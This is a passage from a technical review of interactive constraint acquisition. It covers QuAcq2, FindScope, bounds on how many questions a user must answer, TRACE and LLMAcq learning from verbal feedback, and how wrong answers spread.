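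Privacy offers many similar cases. According to the theory of contextual integrity, whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the sender, the recipient, the person concerned, the type of information and the conditions of the exchange. Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026), in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, give the example of an online shopper's home address. The shopper may give it to the delivery team after buying something, but not to the shop's marketing team or to another customer during a chat about laptops. The fragment "the shopper gives out their home address" breaks no rule by itself, but a cautious person may object because they imagine the recipient is a stranger.

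A survey suggests that people react to missing conditions in this way. In *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity*, Apthorpe, Shvartzshnaider and colleagues (2018) asked 1,731 American adults about household devices sending information to various recipients. Some questions stated a condition, such as the owner's consent, and others stated none. The average respondent found it generally unacceptable to send information to recipients outside the home unless the owner had consented.

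People may fill in a missing value when they should leave it open, and such an answer would mislead QuAcq2. Suppose a person's rule is that a device may send audio recordings to its manufacturer only with consent. This rule has three variables: the information, the recipient and the consent. If the person rejects "audio, manufacturer" while consent is still hidden, FindScope will leave consent out of the scope. The program will then learn to forbid all such recordings and never present the case in which the owner has agreed. A three-variable candidate can express the correct rule, so the rule's dependence on context does not itself cause the error.

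One remedy is to show the evaluator the whole behaviour before asking about part of it. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024), the evaluator first sees an entire trajectory and then labels its consecutive segments. A segment counts as unsafe if the agent enters an unsafe state at any point in it. The researchers chose this definition because they expected labels to be less consistent if evaluators counted unsafe states or used their own discretion. This definition also means the evaluator doesn't have to predict what will happen next.

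Their method faces the same uncertainty as FindScope, because a "no" to a segment does not show which state was unsafe. It labels every state in the segment unsafe and relies on other segments to correct the errors. Chirra and colleagues show that a harmless state will still look unsafe if it appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. Only single-state segments rule this out completely, but shorter segments mean more work for the evaluator. If the person can answer follow-up questions, FindScope avoids this kind of error by asking them.

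FindScope's fragments also come from an example the person has just seen, so Bessiere and colleagues expect them to be easier to judge than a new example. But someone who remembers what was wrong with the full example might keep saying no after the program has hidden the offending part.

A person can therefore safely judge part of a behaviour when that part includes everything that could excuse the behaviour. A few seconds of video may be enough to show that a car overtook dangerously if the surrounding traffic is visible, but a record of the car's own speed and steering is not. A designer could keep details such as recipient, purpose and consent visible in every question, but the program could not then test whether those details matter, and might have to learn the same rule again for each combination of them.

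### Answers that give more than yes or no

Some people can do more than object. Bessiere and colleagues describe three kinds of fuller answer:

| The person names | What QuAcq2 can skip | Effect in the five-variable example |
|---|---|---|
| The variables at fault | FindScope | Naming X2, X3 and X4 saves questions 2 to 5 |
| The broken rule | FindScope and FindC | Naming X2 + X3 ≠ X4 saves questions 2 to 10 |
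| Every broken rule | Both, for several rules at once | The program also learns X1 = X5 immediately |

The program asks nine fewer questions in the second row, but those questions would also have taught it that X2 < X3. It would now have to learn that rule from a later example.

Naming the variables is probably the most practical of the three. In all the experiments Bessiere and colleagues report on QuAcq2 with its time limit, FindScope accounted for more questions than any other part of the algorithm. One experiment used a simplified exam timetable from the University of Western Macedonia in Greece, with 24 exams and 30 time slots. The program started with 276 rules and had to learn 16 more about lecturers' restrictions, such as that of a lecturer who lived far from campus and wanted all her exams on two consecutive days. About 135 of the 260 questions came from FindScope.

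The person who draws up this timetable could easily point to the exams that clash, because the unknown rules only connect exams set by the same lecturer. Bessiere and colleagues estimate that by doing so, the person could have reached a timetable that satisfied every rule after judging about 12 proposed timetables and answering about 41 very simple questions about pairs of exams. They calculated this from the recorded questions and did not test it with the person.

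Naming the broken rule saves more questions but requires the modelling skill that constraint acquisition assumes the user lacks. An explanation in ordinary language may require less skill. Even when users only point to variables, they may leave out one that matters. If the owner of a smart speaker blames "audio" and "manufacturer" but doesn't think to mention consent, QuAcq2 will skip the search that might have shown consent matters.

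## How many questions a person must answer

Simonis describes the number and form of questions as the central topic of research on active constraint acquisition. If a program may ask only about complete examples, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. If it may also ask about partial examples, the number grows much more slowly, although an ordinary Sudoku grid still takes thousands.

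### Questions about complete examples

Suppose a control panel has ten pairs of on/off switches. For each pair, the operator requires the two switches either to match or to differ, and a program has to find out which. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of rules. Every complete setting of the panel satisfies exactly one of these sets, so a rejected setting rules out only one set. In the worst case the program needs 1,023 questions, and each extra pair of switches roughly doubles that number. If the program can ask about part of a setting, it can show one pair with both switches on and leave the rest open, which settles all ten pairs in ten questions.

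Bessière and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that some networks over 2*n* variables take at least 2ⁿ − 1 complete membership queries, even when the program starts with an acceptable example. In their version, each switch has a third position that is always acceptable if both switches in a pair are in it. The printed proof has a gap, because the program could put nine pairs in the third position and test the tenth by itself. If the operator's rules also forbid mixing the third position with the other two, this shortcut disappears and the theorem holds. The shortcut is useful in practice, because a program that knows a harmless setting for everything else can use a complete example in place of a partial one.

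Many problems are far from the worst case. In their 2007 experiments with complete examples, Bessiere and colleagues taught Conacq the rules of a 4 × 4 Sudoku, starting from one correct grid. The program needed 57 answers on average when each question was designed to settle one candidate, and 168 when the questions were optimistic. With randomly chosen examples, it had not converged after 1,000. On random networks of 14 variables, the number of one-candidate questions fell from 99 to 44 as the number of constraints rose from 1 to 40, because the program could deduce more of the rules from one another.

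A person who could check a finished network would need to give fewer answers, though constraint acquisition is meant for people who lack the skill to do this. The program would first propose a network containing every candidate. If the network was wrong, the person would supply an acceptable example that it forbids, and the program would delete all the candidates this example violates. Each correction deletes at least one candidate, so Bessière and colleagues conclude that the number of corrections cannot exceed the size of the basis. In the earlier meeting problem, the examples (1,2,3) and (2,1,2) would be enough.

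### The bound for partial questions

QuAcq2 needs a number of questions that grows no faster than

*m* log *n* + *b*

where *m* is the number of constraints in the target network, *n* is the number of variables and *b* is the number of candidates in the basis. In the proof by Bessiere and colleagues, the first term is the cost of finding the rules and the second is the cost of eliminating the other candidates.

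After a rejection, FindScope finds the variables of one broken rule. If the example has |*Y*| variables and the rule involves |*S*| of them, FindScope asks at most 2|*S*| log₂|*Y*| questions. It halves the group of variables it is searching at each step, so it finds each of the rule's |*S*| variables in about log₂|*Y*| steps. The factor of 2 allows for one extra question per step that leads to no variable. For a rule about two cells in an 81-cell Sudoku grid, the bound is 2 × 2 × 6.3, or about 25 questions.

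The number of questions FindC then needs depends on the relations in the basis and does not grow with *n*. It can still be large if the rule combines or implies many candidates, because the bound for FindC is exponential in the number of those candidates. For a fixed list of relations, however, learning each rule takes on the order of log *n* questions, so learning *m* rules takes on the order of *m* log *n*.

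The formula includes *b* because each time the person accepts an example in the main loop or during FindScope, QuAcq2 deletes at least one candidate, so this can happen at most *b* times. One acceptance usually deletes many candidates. In a Sudoku test with six possible relations for each pair of cells, *m* log₂ *n* was about 5,100 and *b* was 19,440, but QuAcq2 converged after an average of 6,942 questions.

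### The fewest questions any method could ask

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so any method needs at least log₂ *N* answers in the worst case to identify the right network among *N* possibilities.

Suppose a school has 20 lessons and at least three time slots, and each rule forbids two particular lessons from sharing a slot. Divide the lessons into two groups of ten and consider only rules between lessons in different groups. There are 10 × 10 = 100 such pairs of lessons. Each pair may or may not have a rule, which gives 2¹⁰⁰ possible networks.

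No two of these networks permit the same set of timetables. If the first group is in slot 1 and the second in slot 3, and one lesson from each group moves to slot 2, those two are the only lessons from different groups that share a slot. The timetable is then acceptable exactly when no rule separates them. The same argument gives at least 2 to the power (*n*/2)² networks for any even number *n* of lessons. Twenty lessons can therefore require at least 100 answers, and 40 lessons at least 400, whichever questions the program asks. Asking about every pair of lessons separately takes 190 partial questions for 20 lessons, so this simple method is within a factor of two of the minimum.

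Rules that two lessons must share a slot take fewer questions to learn. If maths shares a slot with French and French shares one with sport, then maths shares one with sport. A set of these rules therefore only divides the lessons into groups. There are about 52 trillion ways to divide 20 lessons, so a method needs at least 46 answers to identify the right one.

Bessiere and colleagues compared QuAcq2 with the best possible method for networks built from "equal", "different" and "greater". The table shows how the worst-case number of questions grows with *n*, leaving out constant factors. The QuAcq2 figures hold if every question in its main loop is a complete example that violates as many candidates as possible.

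| Relations in the basis | Values per variable | QuAcq2 | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Equal" only | Two or more | *n* log *n* | *n* log *n* |
| "Greater" only | Two | *n* log *n* | *n* |
| Any other selection | Two | *n* log *n* | *n* log *n* |
| Any selection except "equal" alone | Three or more | *n*² log *n* | *n*² |

With "equal", at most *n* − 1 rules can be independent, because each independent rule joins two separate groups of variables, and that can happen only *n* − 1 times. With "different" and three or more values, the number of independent rules can be proportional to *n*². QuAcq2 runs a separate search for each independent rule, which adds the factor of log *n*. With "greater", if the only values are 0 and 1, a rule that *x* must be greater than *y* means that *x* is 1 and *y* is 0. The program then only has to find out whether each variable is fixed at 1, fixed at 0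 or free, which takes a few questions per variable.

The extra factor can matter in practice. In *New Approaches to Constraint Acquisition*, Bessiere, Daoudi and colleagues ran the original QuAcq on a 9 × 9 Sudoku, with a basis of 6,480 candidate constraints ("equal" and "different" for every pair of cells). QuAcq asked 8,645 questions. A program that tested each candidate separately, with only two cells filled in, would have asked 6,480.

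QuAcq has a large advantage when few of the candidate constraints are real rules. On random networks with 50 variables, 12 constraints and 7,350 candidates, it needed 196 questions on average. On the zebra puzzle, in which the solver works out who lives in which house from a list of clues, the number of questions rose only logarithmically with the number of candidates.

### Asking fewer questions

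At ten seconds each, QuAcq2's 6,942 questions about Sudoku would take a person more than 19 hours to answer. Researchers have tried to reduce the number by learning more from each rejection, choosing better examples and asking about several rules at once.

MQuAcq finds every rule that a rejected example breaks, and *Efficient Multiple Constraint Acquisition* reports that it needs considerably fewer questions than QuAcq. MQuAcq-2, the successor to MQuAcq, also uses patterns in the rules it has already learned. On Jigsaw Sudoku, where irregular shapes replace the 3 × 3 squares, QuAcq2 needed about 6,880 questions. MQuAcq-2 needed 6,458 with a standard constraint solver and 5,042 with an adapted one, which could return partial examples that broke more candidate rules.

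Tsouros, Berden and Guns added two further methods in *Guided Bottom-Up Interactive Constraint Acquisition*. One of them, GrowAcq, starts with a small part of the problem and adds one variable at a time. At each stage, it considers only candidate constraints that involve the new variable. The early examples are therefore shorter, and FindScope has fewer variables to search.

The other method, guided questioning, estimates how likely each candidate is to be a real rule. If many "different" candidates have turned out to be rules, it raises its estimate for the remaining ones. It then compares how many questions two approaches would take. If each candidate has probability *p* of being a rule, testing candidates separately finds a rule after about 1/*p* questions. Breaking many candidates at once and searching for the cause of a rejection takes about log₂ *n* questions for *n* variables, or five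 for 32 variables. If *p* is 25%, separate tests take about four questions, so they are better. If *p* is 10%, they take about ten, so it is better to break many candidates at once, ideally getting a yes.

The table shows the average number of questions over ten runs, all with standard solvers:

| Problem | MQuAcq-2 | MQuAcq-2 with GrowAcq | With GrowAcq and guided questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw Sudoku | 6,458 | 5,863 | 3,963 |
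| Murder-mystery puzzle | 370 | 357 | 250 |
| Random network of 100 variables | 5,708 | 4,804 | 4,820 |
| Eight-mark ruler | 233 | 270 | 100 |
| Factory schedule with 10 jobs | 590 | 786 | 776 |

The combination asked 39% fewer questions on Jigsaw Sudoku and 57% fewer on the ruler, but 32% more on the factory schedule. The schedule has few rules relative to its number of candidates. Most of the variables that GrowAcq adds bring no new rule, so the program uses its questions to eliminate false candidates, and a larger example would eliminate more of them at once. Guidance hardly helps here because every candidate looks unlikely.

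The largest savings come from a different kind of question. In many problems, the person can sort the variables into types, such as the rows, columns and squares of a Sudoku grid. When the program learns that two cells in a row must differ, it can ask whether all the cells in that row must differ. A yes to this generalisation query establishes the rule for all 36 pairs in the row. Bessiere and colleagues added such queries to QuAcq and got their best results by asking about the smallest groups first and giving up on a rule after the first no:

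| Problem | QuAcq alone | Ordinary questions with generalisation | Generalisation queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 8,645 | 260 | 39 |
| Radio frequencies | 1,653 | 151 | 22 |
| 5 × 5 Latin square | 1,129 | 117 | 20 |
| Zebra puzzle | 764 | 257 | 23 |
| Purdey's store (a logic puzzle) | 173 | 82 | 12 |

The total number of questions for Sudoku drops from 8,645 to 299. The order of the queries matters, because a version that asked about the largest groups first and didn't stop early needed 263 generalisation queries instead of 39. The saving also depends on how many types the person recognises. When the program had only a third of the Sudoku types, it still needed 3,583 ordinary questions and 232 generalisation queries.

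Generalisation queries are harder to answer than ordinary ones. To answer "Is this true of all first-year classes?", a person has to judge a general rule instead of a single timetable. *Efficient Multiple Constraint Acquisition* notes that these queries therefore need more expertise. Each answer still gives at most one bit of information. The queries save questions because the types make the program favour regular networks over the enormous number of irregular ones, so they would save few on a problem without such regularity.

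People can also save questions by stating the rules they already know. When Bessiere and colleagues gave QuAcq2 the row and column rules of Jigsaw Sudoku, which make up 648 of its 811 constraints, the number of questions fell from about 6,880 to 1,715. On a radio-frequency problem, giving it 90% of the rules reduced the number from 1,168 to 13. This suggests using constraint acquisition to complete a partly written set of rules, which is more realistic for a person than answering thousands of questions to build one from scratch.

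### The length of a question and the wait before it

Two programs that ask the same number of questions can require very different amounts of effort from the person answering. In Bessiere and colleagues' tests, the average question showed 21.5 of the 81 cells for Sudoku and about 8 of the 25 variables for the zebra puzzle. If a program tested every candidate constraint separately, each Sudoku question would show only two cells, so the method with the most questions need not be the most tiring. These studies count questions and variables but do not measure how long people take to answer or how often they make mistakes.

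The program also needs time to prepare each question. With a limit of about one second for finding an example, QuAcq2 took an average of 0.02 seconds per Sudoku question and never more than about one second. The limit increased the number of questions by at most 7%. On average, QuAcq2 found a correct Sudoku network after 6,939 questions and proved it correct fewer than three questions later, so stopping early would not have saved much effort.

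Reducing the wait between questions can increase the number of questions. Tsouros, Berden and Guns tested a larger factory schedule with 19 jobs, 12 machines and just over a million candidates. MQuAcq-2 asked 8,012 questions, but the longest wait was more than five and a half hours. With GrowAcq, the program asked 10,309 questions and the longest wait was seven seconds.

### Comparing two options

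Reward inference usually involves asking a person which of two options they prefer. This question also has two possible answers, so it yields at most one bit. Preference models such as Bradley–Terry also assume that people sometimes choose the worse option, which reduces the information in each answer. If two options are equally likely to be the better one, and the person picks the better one 73% of the time, each answer provides only about 0.16 bits, and it takes more than six such answers to provide one bit. QuAcq2's bounds assume that every answer is correct, so comparing them directly with counts for noisy preferences would unfairly favor constraint acquisition.

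The number of answers also depends on how many possibilities the designer allows, so learning a reward can take more or fewer answers than learning a constraint network. The nine candidates in the meeting problem allow 512 networks, so identifying one takes at most nine bits. Ranking all 64 schedules from best to worst would take at least 296 comparisons if every order were possible. But a reward model rarely allows every order. It might score a schedule by adding up a few weighted features, such as how early it ends and how many gaps it has. If there are ten weights and each can take 100 values, there are 100¹⁰ combinations, and 67 perfectly reliable answers could in principle identify one. By comparison, learning a network of "different" rules over 20 variables can take at least 100 answers.

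If the reward's weights can take any value, no finite number of two-way answers identifies the reward exactly. The program can only estimate it. With noisy answers, the error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about four times as many comparisons.

Some reward learners avoid this burden by asking only when an answer could improve their next action. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023), a robot starts with a set of possible reward functions and a probability for each. It may ask a person to choose between two actions, and it updates the probabilities after each answer. Before asking, it estimates how much the answer would improve its next action.

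For example, suppose a car's passenger is equally likely to prefer the left or the right lane, and the preferred lane is worth 1 point and the other 0. If the car chooses without asking, it will get 0.5 points on average. A perfectly reliable answer would raise this to 1, so the question is worth 0.5 points. An answer that is right 73% of the time would be worth only 0.23. The car asks when the question's value exceeds a threshold the designer has set.

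In a driving simulation with a simulated passenger, Myers and colleagues found that this method scored higher and asked fewer questions than asking at random times or asking when the program was most uncertain. However, the number of questions in such a test is partly a design choice. They set the threshold to produce the number they wanted, and a lower threshold would produce more questions and usually better driving. QuAcq2 has no such setting because it continues until it converges.

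The two methods therefore end with different kinds of information. If its assumptions hold, QuAcq2 has the exact set of permitted outcomes. The robot has a probability for each possible reward, and it may still be uncertain about any preference that has not yet affected its choices. Constraint learners can also skip questions that don't affect their choices. The household robot that Zhang, Durfee and Singh describe never asks about a box that no best plan would move. But if its task changes and the box is in the way, it has to ask, whereas a robot with a converged network would already have the answer.

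## Learning constraints from explanations in words

Suppose a travel program proposes a four-day trip to Rome for €1,200 and the traveller says no. The problem could be the city, the dates, the hotel or the price, and a program like QuAcq2 would need several more yes-or-no questions to find out. If the traveller says "this exceeds my budget", the program learns what kind of rule the trip broke and can apply that rule to other trips. But the traveller hasn't said how large the budget is or whether it covers meals, so the program has to interpret the sentence and may misread it.

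### How much an explanation can save

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) compares several kinds of feedback on a hidden solution with L steps and S options at each step. A five-digit code, where L = 5 and S = 10, illustrates the difference between them. The table leaves out constant factors.

| What the learner hears after a wrong attempt | Difficulty grows with | For a five-digit code |
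|---|---|---|
| Only that something is wrong | Sᴸ | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | S × L | 50 |
| How to correct the first wrong step | L | 5 |
| The whole solution | A constant | 1 |

In *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025) study a teacher who explains each mistake by naming a feature. If the learner takes a horse for a zebra and points to an earlier zebra as its reason, the teacher answers that this animal is a horse and has no stripes. They construct a problem in which the best learner makes at most one mistake with such explanations, while no learner can guarantee any limit on its mistakes if it is given only the correct labels.

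### Testing a stated rule before adopting it

A program that adopts every rule it is given can exclude good options because of one misunderstanding. Li and colleagues' TRACE algorithm tests each stated rule before adopting it. It searches a tree in which each node is a set of constraints. The root is the empty set, and each branch adds one candidate constraint from the basis.

1. TRACE picks a candidate and adds it to the constraints it has already committed to.
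2. It shows the person an example that satisfies the enlarged set and reads the comment. It repeats this for a fixed number of rounds, 15 by default.
3. If any comment contradicts the enlarged set, TRACE rejects the candidate and does not propose it again from the same node.
4. If no comment does, TRACE commits to the candidate and moves down the tree.
5. When it runs out of candidates or rounds, it returns an example that satisfies everything it has committed to.

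For each comment, TRACE uses a detector to check whether the comment contradicts the set under test, and an extractor to try to name a rule that the example broke. Suppose TRACE is testing "from the 1980s" in a film recommender. "I wanted something from the 90s" contradicts that set and also names a new candidate. "I wanted a comedy" names a candidate but doesn't contradict the set, because the user may want a comedy from the 1980s. One version of the algorithm, TRACE-Falsification, uses only the detector and picks candidates at random. The other, TRACE-Identification, also uses the extractor and tries the named candidates first.

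Li and colleagues print a full run of the second version. The simulated user wanted television sports programmes from the 1980s, and the basis held 36 candidates. The program recommended three titles in each round.

| Candidate | Rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Film | 1 | Rejected |
| TV show | 15 | Committed |
| From the 1980s | 15 | Committed |
| Sport | 15 | Committed |

The first comment was that the titles were not all TV shows, not exclusively sport and not from the 1980s. The comment ruled out "film" and mentioned all three true constraints. The program then spent 45 rounds testing those constraints, while the simulated user repeated the same comment up to 15 times in a row, which few people would put up with.

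As with Conacq, a lack of objections doesn't confirm a rule. If a user has no preference about genre and TRACE tests "comedy", it will commit to a rule that the user doesn't have. TRACE also has a narrower aim than QuAcq2. It looks for constraints that permit only things the user would accept, and these constraints may forbid many acceptable things too.

### The two bounds

Let H be the number of candidates, K the number of true constraints and δ the chance of failure that the designer will tolerate. When TRACE picks candidates at random, each pick has at least a 1/H chance of being a particular true constraint. After N picks, that constraint is still missing with probability at most e^(−N/H). Keeping the total risk for all K constraints below δ/2 takes

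H × ln(2K/δ) tests.

The other half of δ covers the risk of committing to a harmful candidate. If each round exposes a harmful set with probability at least *q*, the set survives *m* rounds with probability at most (1 − *q*)ᵐ. For N tests, ln(2N/δ)/*q* rounds per test are enough to keep the total risk at or below δ/2.

The extractor removes the dependence on H. Let *p* be the chance that it names a missing true constraint when a comment contradicts the tested set. Each true constraint then costs about 1/*p* failed tests to discover, or K/*p* for all of them. The proven bound is

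(64/*p*) × (K + ln(4/δ)) tests.

For example, take three true constraints, a 5% chance of failure, and *p* and *q* both equal to one half:

| Candidates | Without named rules | With named rules |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 173 tests of 18 rounds (3,114 rounds) | 945 tests of 22 rounds (20,790 rounds) |
| 10,000 | 47,875 tests of 29 rounds (about 1.39 million rounds) | 945 tests of 22 rounds (20,790 rounds) |

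With 36 candidates, the bound is worse with named rules than without them, because of the factor of 64. Named rules give the better bound only above roughly 200 candidates. Both bounds are far above the four tests and 46 rounds in the printed run, so they are more useful for showing how these counts grow than for predicting them.

The K/*p* bound relies on strong assumptions about extraction. The extractor may miss a rule, but it must never output one that the user doesn't have. The detector must never report a contradiction while the tested set still permits one of the best options. Every false candidate must also be incompatible with the true constraints. If the user wants a particular decade, a wrong decade is incompatible. If the user doesn't care about the decade, "from the 1980s" is false but compatible with everything they want, so the K/*p* bound no longer applies, although the bound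 that grows with H still does.

### What the experiments measured

In the film task, Li and colleagues simulated 100 users with hidden preferences about type, decade, genre and age rating. The comments came from templates. TRACE-Identification, with five rounds per test, returned an acceptable list for 73% of users when it could show at most 20 lists, and for 86% when it could show 60. Three methods that prompt a language model to improve its suggestions received the same named rules but reached at most 42% and 48%, respectively.

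These baselines used Qwen3-4B, a small model that had to generate titles itself. TRACE used no language model in this task. It parsed the templates with fixed rules and generated titles that were guaranteed to satisfy the constraints, so part of its lead may come from how it generated suggestions.

A second comparison shows the value of testing more directly. Li and colleagues gave the same template reader to programs that adopted each named rule immediately. The best of them succeeded for 23% of users, against 90% for TRACE with 15 rounds per test. They then corrupted the named rules by replacing some with a wrong value of the same kind, such as the wrong decade:

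| Share of names corrupted | TRACE-Identification | Best program that adopts rules immediately |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 23% |
| 20% | 74% | 16% |
| 50% | 60% | 8% |

Shorter tests save the user a lot of effort. With one round per test, TRACE needed 4.4 rounds on average and still succeeded for 65% of users.

The researchers used Mastermind, a game in which the player guesses a hidden sequence of colours, to vary the number of candidates. With three positions and between 3 and 20 colours, there were 9 to 60 candidates. Without named rules, success fell from 100% to 74% as the number of colours rose, and the average number of tests grew from 9 to 51. With named rules, success stayed at 99% or 100%, but the average number of tests still rose from 4 to 18. A likely reason is that a guess is less often exactly right when there are more colours, so the comments confirm fewer positions and *p*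 falls.

A program can produce an acceptable result without having learned all of the person's rules. In the film task without corruption, 90% of TRACE's final lists were acceptable, but it had committed to all of the user's true constraints in only 59% of runs. The model that writes the result can also fail to satisfy constraints that TRACE has found. In a travel-planning test with 50 requests, with Qwen3-4B writing the plans, TRACE found all the stated requirements in 84% of cases, but only 16% of the final plans passed every check. With the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 86% and 90%.

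### Learning without a list of candidates

TRACE still needs a basis that contains the person's rules. *Active Constraint Acquisition Using Large Language Models* (Mechqrane and Bessiere, 2026) describes in full an algorithm without this requirement, called AcqNogoods. When the person rejects an example, AcqNogoods uses a search much like FindScope to find a smallest unacceptable fragment. It then forbids exactly that combination of values, which constraint programmers call a nogood.

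In the earlier meeting problem, A and B could not share a slot and B had to come before C. If the person rejected (1,1,2), AcqNogoods would learn only that A and B cannot both be in slot 1. It would need 13 or 14 nogoods to express the two rules. It would also have to show the person all 18 acceptable schedules before stopping, because it has no candidates from which to predict the answers. But it can learn rules that nobody anticipated. When A was banned from slot 4, no network in the earlier version space fitted, whereas AcqNogoods would store the ban as one more nogood.

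Mechqrane and Bessiere designed AcqNogoods as the foundation for LLMAcq, which first appeared in *Using Large Language Models to Improve Query-based Constraint Acquisition* (2024). In LLMAcq, the person explains each rejection in a sentence. A language model identifies which of 11 relations the sentence expresses, such as "all different" or "these add up to 40", and which variables it concerns. The program then asks the person whether the resulting constraint is correct. If the person says no, or if the constraint is already known, the program searches for a smaller unacceptable fragment and collects a new explanation at each rejection. If it cannot interpret any of these explanations, it stores a nogood.

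The table compares the average number of questions, including requests to confirm a constraint. In Kakuro, the numbers in each block of a grid must differ and add up to a given total.

| Problem | QuAcq2 | LLMAcq with a small Mistral model |
|---|---|---|
| Purdey's store | 180 | 34 |
| Zebra puzzle | 572 | 59 |
| Sudoku | 6,948 | 53 |
| Kakuro with one solution | Did not finish | 49 |
| Kakuro with 93 solutions | Did not finish | 60 |

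QuAcq2 failed on Kakuro because its basis needed more than four million candidate constraints for the sums alone. On Sudoku, LLMAcq saved questions mostly because the simulated user stated rules about whole rows, columns and squares. Generalisation queries cut the total to 299 in the same way. When the user could mention only the two cells that clashed, LLMAcq needed 1,698 questions, and some of the networks it learned were slightly wrong.

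To find out how people explain errors, Mechqrane and Bessiere showed ten faulty Sudoku grids to 12 students with no training in constraint programming. No student's explanation was as narrow as a single pair of cells. The researchers turned the 120 answers into templates and used them to simulate each student. LLMAcq, now with a larger Mistral model, learned the correct rules in every run, after 57 questions on average. The count was 47 with the clearest student's sentences and 75 with the least clear student's, because sentences like "there are two 9s on the same column" left out which column.

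This was an easy test of interpretation. The students knew the puzzle well, and shading showed them where each error was. The language model also received a description of the grid that listed the cells in every row, column and square. Without this description, the model responded with a question about what a row was and learned nothing.

LLMAcq also usually stops early, after ten acceptable examples in a row, on the assumption that it has found all the rules. This worked for Sudoku with explanations about whole rows, but it also explains how the runs with narrow explanations could end with incomplete networks.

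### A robot with fixed rules and personal ones

*Coloring Between the Lines* (Silver, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025) separates the rules that a robot learns from the rules that keep it safe. In the main example, a robot arm feeds a person who cannot eat unaided. Engineers write constraints that prevent collisions and keep every movement physically possible. Many plans usually satisfy these constraints, and the robot uses learned personal constraints to choose among them.

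The robot stores some personal constraints as text. It asks which sauce the person wants, and a language model summarises the answers so far. At the next meal, the model uses the summary to judge whether this person would like a particular sauce with the food on the plate. Other constraints are numerical, such as how much of the person's view the arm may block.

When the robot is free to explore, it picks the safe option whose personal constraints it is least sure about. In a simulated bedroom, a user had enjoyed *1984*. The robot already expected the user to like *Fahrenheit 451*, so it offered *The Double Helix* instead and learned that the user disliked nonfiction. This strategy needs a measure of uncertainty, but the language model was extremely confident even when it was wrong. Silver and colleagues reduced the problem by asking the model for a rating from 0 to 10 instead of a yes or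 no.

They tested the system online with 60 people, who each judged the robot's choices for five meals. After giving feedback on the first meal, participants significantly preferred the personalised choices at every later meal. One person also had the fifth meal with the real robot, which moved the plate to keep their view clear and later did the same with a drink it had not handled before.

Keeping the two kinds of constraint separate also lets the robot drop personal constraints when it can't satisfy them. In a simulated kitchen that often lacked the ingredients for a user's preferred meal, a robot that treated personal constraints as binding served a meal in only 31% of tasks. A robot that could drop them always served one, but it met the preferences in only 21% of tasks. It could also tell the user why it hadn't met them. If the language model misinterprets a taste in sauces, the person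 gets the wrong sauce, but the arm still avoids collisions. This protection depends on the engineers' constraints being correct, and it doesn't cover safety rules that the person has to supply, such as avoiding an allergen.

### When the interpreter is wrong

QuAcq2's guarantee already depends on the basis and on the person giving yes-or-no answers, and with explanations it can also depend on whoever or whatever interprets the words.

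The test with corrupted names showed that TRACE works well with an unreliable extractor, but that test left the detector intact. When Li and colleagues replaced the rule-based detector in TRACE-Falsification with Qwen3-4B, the share of users who saw an acceptable list at any point fell from 57% to 21%. One reported contradiction is enough to reject a candidate, so a single false alarm can eliminate a true constraint. If a detector raises a false alarm in 5% of rounds, a true constraint passes a 15-round test only 46% of the time, and three true constraints all pass their first test only 10% of the time. Longer tests protect against false rules but make it more likely that a true constraint is rejected.

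More feedback doesn't help if the model consistently misreads it. Xu and colleagues allow for noisy comments, but their guarantee holds only if, on average, the true account of what the person wants fits the comments at least as well as any false one. If a model always takes "budget" to mean the price of the hotel, further complaints about the budget will only reinforce the error.

Bar Oz and colleagues found a more general weakness in learning from explanations. A correct explanation can greatly speed up learning, but they proved that some problems that are easy with a perfect explainer cannot be learned reliably once the explainer can err. Learning from labels alone does not have this weakness. If a learner can master a problem with labels from a perfect teacher, it can also do almost as well as possible with labels from an imperfect one. The same is true of explanations from some kinds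 of teacher.

LLMAcq asks the person to confirm every constraint. If the person answers correctly and the program doesn't stop early, it learns the right network however poor the language model is, because the model's misunderstandings only add questions. Mechqrane and Bessiere suggest that users who value convenience could skip the confirmations and trust the model. But on the zebra puzzle, the person had to reject about four of the 20 constraints that the small Mistral model proposed in the main part of the algorithm.

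Even users who check every constraint may approve a plausible one without noticing what it excludes. *Overcoming Over-Fitting in Constraint Acquisition via Query-Driven Interactive Refinement* describes a way to check constraints with examples. Its program infers possible rules from a few accepted solutions, then shows the oracle new examples that break one of those rules. If the oracle accepts such an example, the rule is false, and the program looks for a version that covers fewer variables. TRACE cannot make this check, because it shows only examples that obey the candidate constraint. The travel program could make it after the traveller says "this exceeds my budget". If the program has inferred a limit of €100 a night for the hotel, it can propose a trip with a €150 hotel and a total price of €800. If the traveller accepts that trip, the inferred limit is wrong.

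## Wrong, uncertain and conflicting answers

The guarantees for Conacq.2 and QuAcq2 assume that every answer is correct. In the test with students' sentences, LLMAcq used an average of 57 questions on Sudoku. Someone who makes one mistake per hundred answers has a 56% chance of answering 57 questions without an error. The original QuAcq used 8,645 questions on Sudoku, and the same person would make about 86 mistakes in answering them.

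### How one wrong answer spreads

In the earlier meeting example, A and B may not share a slot and B must come before C, so 18 of the 64 schedules are acceptable. The table shows what an active learner can end up with if the person answers only one question wrongly.

| Wrong answer | Rules learned | Acceptable schedules forbidden | Unacceptable schedules permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to (1,1,2) | B < C | 0 | 6 |
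| "No" to (2,1,2) | A ≠ B, B < C, A ≠ C | 6 | 0 |
| "Yes" to (1,3,2) | A ≠ B, B ≠ C, A < C | 10 | 4 |

In the first row, the person has already accepted (1,2,3) and (2,1,2), so A ≠ B is the only undecided candidate that (1,1,2) violates. The false "yes" deletes it. A correct "no" to (2,2,3) would now expose the mistake, because every remaining network accepts (2,2,3). But the program never asks about (2,2,3), because it asks only about examples that violate an undecided candidate, and this one violates none.

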